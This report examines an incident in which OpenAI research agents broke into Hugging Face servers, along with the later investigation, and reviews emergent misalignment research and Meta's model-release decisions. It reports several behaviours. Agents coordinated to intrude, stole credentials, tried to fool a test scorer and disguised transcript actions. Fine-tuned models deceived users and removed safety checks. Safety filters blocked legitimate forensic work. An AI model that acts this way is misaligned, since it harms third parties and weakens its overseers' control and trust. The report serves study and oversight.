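| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine alerts. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

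Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave weeks before the intrusion but failed to act on the signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders who dealt with the problem on 5 July didn't know how important the agents' message board was.

OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

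The published accounts don't entirely agree. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But the alert of 19 July concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems and didn't point to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies therefore needed each other's evidence to connect the intrusion to OpenAI.

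OpenAI's two accounts differ by a day on when it first spoke to Hugging Face. Its technical report gives 17 July, while the timeline it presented at a security conference, quoted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), gives 16 July. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected its data.

The disagreement about motive matters more, because developers would need different remedies for an agent that looks up answers and one that tries to deceive its examiners. OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how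 to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that a scorer would check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. In August OpenAI also described this reasoning, though it still called looking up solutions a primary driver.

### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face wanted to use language models on a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. An attacker and an investigator may submit the same code, so a filter that checks only the text can't easily distinguish between them.

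The company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, but it doesn't say how accurate the results were. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that GLM-5.2 also helped to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's notice mentions the model only in connection with the later analysis.

Wijk and colleagues had the same problem in OpenAI's own offices. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, and its cyber filters interfered until OpenAI gave them a version without them. They called the unfiltered version crucial to their work. Their experience makes Hugging Face's complaint more credible, but it also shows that a closed model can do forensic work if its owner agrees to remove the filters.

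The refusals quickly became a political issue. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said American models shouldn't have limits on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before.

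Sacks's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The intruding agents were also running with reduced safeguards, so the case is an odd argument for removing safeguards from everyone's models. It would be better to remove particular filters for people who can show that they are defenders.

### Does vetted access solve the problem?

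OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the intrusion and invited other defenders to apply. This partly answers the complaint about refusals, provided an organisation is approved before it needs help. Neither company seems to have published a test of whether models in the programme accept the kind of logs that other models rejected. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Even approved customers can lose access, as they did when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 keeps working.

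Hugging Face said a second benefit of using GLM-5.2 was that neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. Vetted access to a hosted model can't provide this in the same way, because the provider receives a copy of whatever the model analyses and the customer has to trust the provider to protect it. Hugging Face didn't name the companies whose models it tried, but if OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face was sending evidence to the company whose agents were responsible for the attack.

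The privacy benefit was incomplete because the blocked requests had already gone to outside providers. It also requires the staff and hardware to run a large model, which Hugging Face had but many smaller organisations don't. The company advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

### What the invited investigators could see

Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its servers. OpenAI held most of the evidence about why, including the agents' instructions, reasoning and messages to each other. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions in July. OpenAI promised a report but at first gave no date.

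On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents thought and did. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it added a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

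They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many identified the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the group. According to OpenAI's own report, 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved.

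#### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI limited the period under investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' behaviour from May until then and their takeover of further OpenAI systems after 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. It didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies, or how training had produced the behaviour.

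OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they point out.

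OpenAI's feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit that some of their editorial decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on future invitations have an incentive to soften their criticism.

#### What they could not verify

The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request data and largely trust that OpenAI had supplied what they asked for. They saw no sign that OpenAI had altered the transcripts.

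However, the agents had altered some of the transcripts. At least 7 per cent contained actions that agents had disguised while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a while, and it often accepted an agent's own view of its behaviour. They found no evidence that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie.

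They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The two reports are therefore separate accounts based largely on the same company's records.

A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of setting very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring investigations after serious incidents, by something more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The accusation is somewhat harsh, since OpenAI repeatedly supplied more data than it had planned to. But OpenAI could also have refused, and the public would then have had only OpenAI's account.

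### Who answers for the damage?

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with cyber tests (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion, but it is harder to say what legal consequences should follow. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Schneier asks why OpenAI shouldn't face charges under the US computer crime law. He compares the case with the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. He also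 suspects that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

OpenAI did slow its model development. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Under new rules for severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule in June might have stopped the test two weeks before the intrusion.

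OpenAI alone decided when the pause should end and whether its new safeguards were good enough. The METR and Redwood investigation had specifically excluded that last question.

### Embedded evaluators

Even a thorough test of OpenAI's public products could have missed this danger, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they can follow training and internal use. Apollo has been preparing to do this work, so it has a stake in the proposal.

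In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits or evaluations.

The promises did not specify who would control the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it would approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made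 major redactions.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, also raised doubts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

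Anthropic has since brought in evaluators with fewer ties of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI moved more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, on 16 November. He praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers much weaker than Altman's promise.

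Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, which could make an evaluator's access much less useful.

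Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish what they find. OpenAI's claim that its monitoring would have caught the agents a day early would be a good first test. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

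### Would open weights have helped?

After the intrusion, METR described what an independent investigator needs, which The Decoder summarised in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Open weights would have fully met only one of these needs.

| What investigators need | What they got from OpenAI | Would open weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| To run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model | Yes |
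| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps | No |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | No |
| To search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope | No |
| To retrain without some of the data | Outside the agreed scope | Only if the data and code were also public |

With the weights, researchers could have given the main model additional impossible tasks and measured how often it tried to break out. They could also have tested OpenAI's claim that models are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. But the weights hold no record of which agent sent a message on 11 July or what OpenAI's staff knew in May.

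Publishing a model that had just broken into another company would also have been reckless. OpenAI could instead let a few investigators run it on isolated computers.

An attack with an open-weight model could have been harder to trace. Hugging Face at first thought the intruders might be using one. If the intruders had been running it on their own machines, there would have been no developer with transcripts to share and no OpenAI security team to find the stolen credentials. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 to work out what happened on its own servers, but it might never have learned who was behind the attack.

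## Emergent misalignment: how one safety finding was followed up

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion depended on OpenAI for almost everything they saw. Most safety research starts from an experiment rather than an incident, and outsiders can do more of it by themselves. The follow-up work on emergent misalignment is a good test of how much more. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning teaches a model one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and the model then behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers first reported this in February 2025. By the end of 2026, university groups, independent researchers and OpenAI had all followed it up, some with open-weight models and some without.

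### The first experiment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant replies with code containing security flaws. They did this through OpenAI's API, without access to the model's weights. They then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment (roughly, how well it fits what a decent assistant would say) and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count.

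Nature Asia's *人工知能*, a Japanese press summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. One misaligned answer was that AI should enslave humanity.

The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers selected. On a list of 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the model behaved in general.

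As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code, but this time the user asked for it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code therefore couldn't explain the effect by itself, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

Nature Asia notes that Betley and colleagues found the effect in several models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Experts in a survey had failed to predict the result. With GPT-4o, the researchers could see only that the answers had changed, because they couldn't look inside the model for the cause.

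### Smaller models and a direction inside them

Turner and colleagues (2025) asked how small an experiment could still produce emergent misalignment. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complex a change it can make, and the lowest possible rank is 1.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Turner and colleagues tested models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and add-ons as small as one rank-1 change to one part of a model. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent, which made it easier to study than the original. Turner and colleagues published models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous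 extreme sports tips.

Experiments of this size need little computing power. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives a time of 20 to 75 minutes for one comparable fine-tuning run on a single high-end graphics chip.

Soligo and colleagues (2025), working with a similar model, looked for the cause in its intermediate numbers, called activations. Their method has three steps:

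1. Record the activations for misaligned answers and for aligned ones.
2. Average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, v, which researchers treat as a direction inside the model.
3. Change the activations h while the model is answering. Adding some multiple of the direction, so that h becomes h + αv, is called steering. Researchers can also remove the direction altogether.

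Adding the direction made a well-behaved model misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models behave better, which suggests that different kinds of bad training data had a similar effect inside the model. Researchers need white-box access to the models for every step of this work.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why a model learns to behave badly in general when its training data only requires it to behave badly in one area. They trained models to learn only the narrow habit by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour. This worked, so a narrow solution exists. But the general solution fitted the training data better and held up better when the model was disturbed, which would explain why ordinary fine-tuning tends to find it.

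### OpenAI's study of GPT-4o

OpenAI published a study in June 2025, the same month as Turner's and Soligo's first papers. In it, Wang and colleagues investigated when emergent misalignment occurs, why, and how to reverse it.

They first widened the experiment to eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. For instance, a model trained on bad advice about cars gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion for making money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

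Two further tests required models that only OpenAI had. The first used a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice affected it about as much as it affected the normal version. The second used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This also produced misalignment, although a reward carries much less information than a full example of a bad answer. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

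#### The toxic persona

OpenAI studied GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits them into patterns called features. Goodfire used the same kind of tool on DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the base model behind GPT-4o, then narrowed down the features.

1. It ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activity rose. It kept the top 1,000.
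2. It steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, allowing no more than 10 per cent of the answers to become incoherent, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment.
3. It read the texts that activated those ten most strongly, to work out what they represented.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several other features were related to sarcasm.

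A possible explanation this suggests is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who would give such advice, and those characters also do other bad things.

#### An early warning and a cure

The feature may also help detect misalignment early. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but a tester with black-box access would have missed this because GPT-4o still passed every test of its answers. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code.

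GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero for misalignment on the main test. But the toxic persona was more active in this model, and on other tests it was more likely to deceive users and to remove safety checks.

The effect looked easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to zero. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* added a second explanation, that bad fine-tuning also weakens features tied to the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Strengthening the main feature reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models OpenAI tested, without making their answers incoherent.

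### What researchers found in 2026

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's features in GPT-4o, but they can look for similar ones in open-weight models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four such models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.5 per cent after training on good advice on the same subjects.

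They then steered each model with about 30 promising features. A fifth of the features caused misalignment. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B much like OpenAI's toxic persona, raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, well above what fine-tuning had achieved. The team also tried randomly chosen features in three of the models, and these had almost no effect. This is good evidence that OpenAI's result wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o.

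Vetter and colleagues also asked where the features come from. They searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did. Similarly, OpenAI had found that flawed human-written answers caused almost no misalignment unless the model also became incoherent. Accidental misalignment from ordinary human text may therefore be less likely than the first experiments suggested. The web documents were only a stand-in for training data, because the developers of these four models haven't published theirs the way Ai2 did for OLMo 3.

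#### Was the pattern there before fine-tuning?

Nadaf, an independent researcher, looked for the persona in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that nobody had yet misaligned. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences were similar across four unrelated topics.

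Blocking this pattern throughout a bad fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it isn't yet a practical safeguard for fine-tuning.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Like Nadaf's result, this fits OpenAI's idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model. Nadaf's experiment can't show whether that something came from the original training text, because the Qwen model had already been trained as an assistant.

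#### Doubts about the measurements

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good fine-tuning. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. The models' apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for differences in answer length.

That casts some doubt on OpenAI's fix but doesn't refute it, because the models and data were different. An outsider could in principle test this part of the study, since checking whether length explains OpenAI's result requires only fine-tuning GPT-4o and reading its answers.

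A more basic problem is how emergent misalignment is usually measured. Many studies still use a handful of questions and report a single percentage of misaligned answers. That percentage depends on the questions, the grader and the cut-off scores, and it can rise simply because fine-tuning has made a model less capable.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a more careful test called EMERGE. Its 3,202 items cover eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. For each fine-tuned model, EMERGE leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained on bad medical advice, for example, would be expected to give more of it. It compares the model's scores on the remaining items with those of the same model before fine-tuning and, where possible, those of a copy trained on good answers to the same prompts.

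Domingues and colleagues ran this on eight open-weight models and 13 sets of bad training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues noticed a milder version of this in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code led to more talk of control and training on bad advice led to more harmful recommendations. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, and a fix that works for one kind of misbehaviour may not work for another. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences may be due to chance.

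### Do small models predict larger ones?

The broad effect of emergent misalignment seems to carry over from small models to large ones. If large models behaved differently, cheap experiments on small ones would be much less useful. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent. This is close to the highest rate that Turner and colleagues got from a model a fifth of the size. GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, also showed a strong effect when trained on bad advice.

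The details carry over less well, especially for insecure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found almost no effect in two smaller Qwen2.5 models but a strong one in the 32-billion-parameter version. In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter model, copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and copies trained on the same code presented as educational did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The original experiment's control therefore didn't work in this model, at least when Nadaf judged it by its answers. A more sensitive measure, based on how the first step of training shifted the model's preferences between good and bad answers, did show a small difference in the expected direction.

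A researcher who had tried the first experiment only on a small open model could easily have concluded that there was no effect. Training small models on bad advice works much better, which is probably why so many later studies do it.

The fine-tuning method matters too. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment from training on insecure code fell almost to zero as the rank of the LoRA add-on rose from 1 to 64, and it was similarly low with full fine-tuning. But Vetter and colleagues found strong effects from training on bad advice at rank 32 in models less than a third of the size, so a relationship between rank and misalignment found in one experiment may not hold in another.

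Thinking Machines' Inkling, one of the largest open-weight models, has about 14 times as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B. Apart from OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, the studies of internal features only cover models with up to 27 billion parameters. It is still unclear how well the persona explanation holds for the leading models of 2026.

### Who needed access to what

| Date | Study | Models | Access needed |
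|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | API with fine-tuning |
| February 2025 | Betley and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and others | Open weights |
| June 2025 | Turner and colleagues | Open models from 0.5 billion parameters | Open weights |
| June 2025 | Soligo and colleagues | An open model like Turner's | Open weights |
| June 2025 | Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, o3-mini | OpenAI staff only |
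| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | OpenAI staff only |
| April 2026 | *Activation Steering* | Llama 3.3 70B | Open weights |
| July 2026 | Nadaf | Qwen2.5 14B | Open weights |
| August 2026 | Vetter and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | Open weights and published sparse autoencoders |
| November 2026 | Domingues and colleagues | Eight open models | Open weights |

Researchers made the discovery on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, without access to the weights. It is therefore evidence for the value of such APIs, which let outsiders change a closed model and study the result, but not evidence that open release speeds up research. OpenAI took some risk by offering this access. Wang and colleagues point out that a customer could deliberately misalign a model by fine-tuning it on data that looks harmless enough to pass the company's checks.

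However, fine-tuning through an API limits what researchers can learn. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes results from GPT-4o-mini that suggest hidden moderation, either during fine-tuning or when the model answers. Such moderation may protect users, but it obscures the results, as closed models' filters did in DeepSeek's tests. Once GPT-4o leaves the API, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to rerun the original emergent misalignment experiment on it.

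Outsiders needed model weights to search for the cause. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no closed model is known to give outsiders access to its internal states. Soligo's direction, Nadaf's block and Vetter's features all depend on those states. With only GPT-4o, university researchers could have kept identifying training sets that cause misalignment, but they would have had to wait for OpenAI to examine the model's internal states.

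They might not have had to wait long, since OpenAI published in the same month as Soligo and colleagues. But open weights clearly provided independence. Two groups reached similar explanations by different methods on different models, and people with no connection to either group could then test both explanations.

Only OpenAI could have found the toxic persona in GPT-4o, or compared the model with a version that had no refusal training. Computing power wasn't much of an obstacle for most of the other experiments. EMERGE needed 200 fine-tuned models, including the benign controls. Fine-tuning them at 20 to 75 minutes each would take very roughly 70 to 250 hours on one chip, plus time for testing. Similar work on a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would need far more hardware, even though its weights are free.

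### Tools from closed developers

Closed and open research overlap more than the table may suggest. Google keeps Gemini's weights private, but it publishes the smaller Gemma models and a set of sparse autoencoders for them, called Gemma Scope, which covers every layer of Gemma 2 9B. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how safety behaviour varies with language, used Gemma Scope but required training 60 new autoencoders for a Llama and a Qwen model.

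Vetter and colleagues also used Gemma Scope and found their strongest feature with it. The published tools are useful but probably coarser than OpenAI's, because the autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 features, an eighth of the number OpenAI had for GPT-4o.

In 2025 Anthropic released code for circuit tracing, a method for mapping how features inside a model combine to produce an answer. The code works on some small open-weight models, but Claude's weights remain private. OpenAI pointed researchers to Turner's open-weight models and published data from its own study. All three companies benefit when outsiders improve methods that the companies can then use on their own models, and they don't have to release any weights that rivals would want.

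These contributions don't make the companies' own results repeatable. Wang and colleagues presented their study in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, but readers still can't run the sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o. They can only check whether open models behave the same way, as Vetter's did.

The same is true of Engels and Nanda's 2026 blackmail experiment with Gemini. An outsider could try the same fix on an open model, but if it failed, nobody outside Google could tell whether the original result was wrong or Gemini was different.

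### Has anyone measured the pace?

One finding that led to many follow-up studies can't show that open weights speed up safety research in general. A count of safety papers by the type of model they use would help, but none seems to exist. The closest counts cover AI research or science as a whole.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers that used open models in ways that require the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. Researchers using closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and study the answers. Most of the studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed weights. The history of emergent misalignment fits this pattern fairly well, with the important exception that Betley fine-tuned GPT-4o through an API. But CSET chose the open-model papers because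 they needed weights, so its counts can't be used to estimate what share of research needs them.

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) used software to find 157,446 scientific papers from all fields, dated January 2023 to June 2026, that studied language models or used them as research tools.

| Papers from January to June 2026 | Used an open-weight family (%) | Used GPT (%) | Used Qwen (%) |
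|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with one family of models | 44.0 | 44.2 | 22.0 |
| Papers with several families | 87.2 | 64.6 | 62.1 |

In 2023, GPT models appeared in 80.9 per cent of the papers that used a single model family. Much of the shift since then has been to Chinese models, which made up about 60 per cent of the open-weight choices in single-family papers in 2026. Dunivin therefore doubts that scientists are choosing openness for its own sake. They may want a model that is cheap, capable and good in their language, and many such models happen to have open weights. Research on emergent misalignment relies heavily on Qwen, so part of this American and European safety work depends on Alibaba continuing to publish Qwen's weights.

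These figures show which models researchers use, but the pace of safety research remains unmeasured. Measuring it would require collecting many safety findings and recording how long each took to be independently replicated, explained and fixed, with and without open weights. Even then, the comparison would be difficult because researchers may choose open models for the easiest questions.

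## Meta's Llama and Muse models: why developers open or close

Researchers who work with open weights depend on companies to keep publishing them. Meta published the weights of its main language models from 2023 to 2025, but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. Six months later it released the weights of a version of Muse Spark, three days after announcing better models that remain closed. Meta has given principled reasons for most of these decisions, but its commercial position explains them at least as well.

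### Llama, 2023 to 2025

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, and only for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed most commercial use, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. The leak may have made openness seem to have fewer drawbacks, but Meta gave other reasons for releasing the weights.

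Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company publishes its models in an essay in July 2024, when it released Llama 3.1. One main reason was commercial. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him as wanting to avoid "a competitor's closed ecosystem" that could restrict what Meta builds. He added that publishing models wouldn't cut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's, because Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to them. His other main reason, quoted by Fortune (2025), was political. He argued that open source would stop power from concentrating in a few companies.

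Llama 4 followed in April 2025 with open weights but no technical report, which helped halve Meta's transparency score. By then the Llama family had done only moderately well with users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would bring new safety risks. The concern may well have been sincere, but it also suited Meta, which was about to spend heavily on catching up.

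### Muse Spark: closed, then partly open

Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta released the unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 but withheld its weights. Only invited partners could use the API, an arrangement Fortune (2026) considered even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

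The Next Web (2026) offers a more commercial explanation, that a company trying to catch up doesn't want to show its rivals its methods. Jewish World Review adds that Meta had begun to favour models it could charge for.

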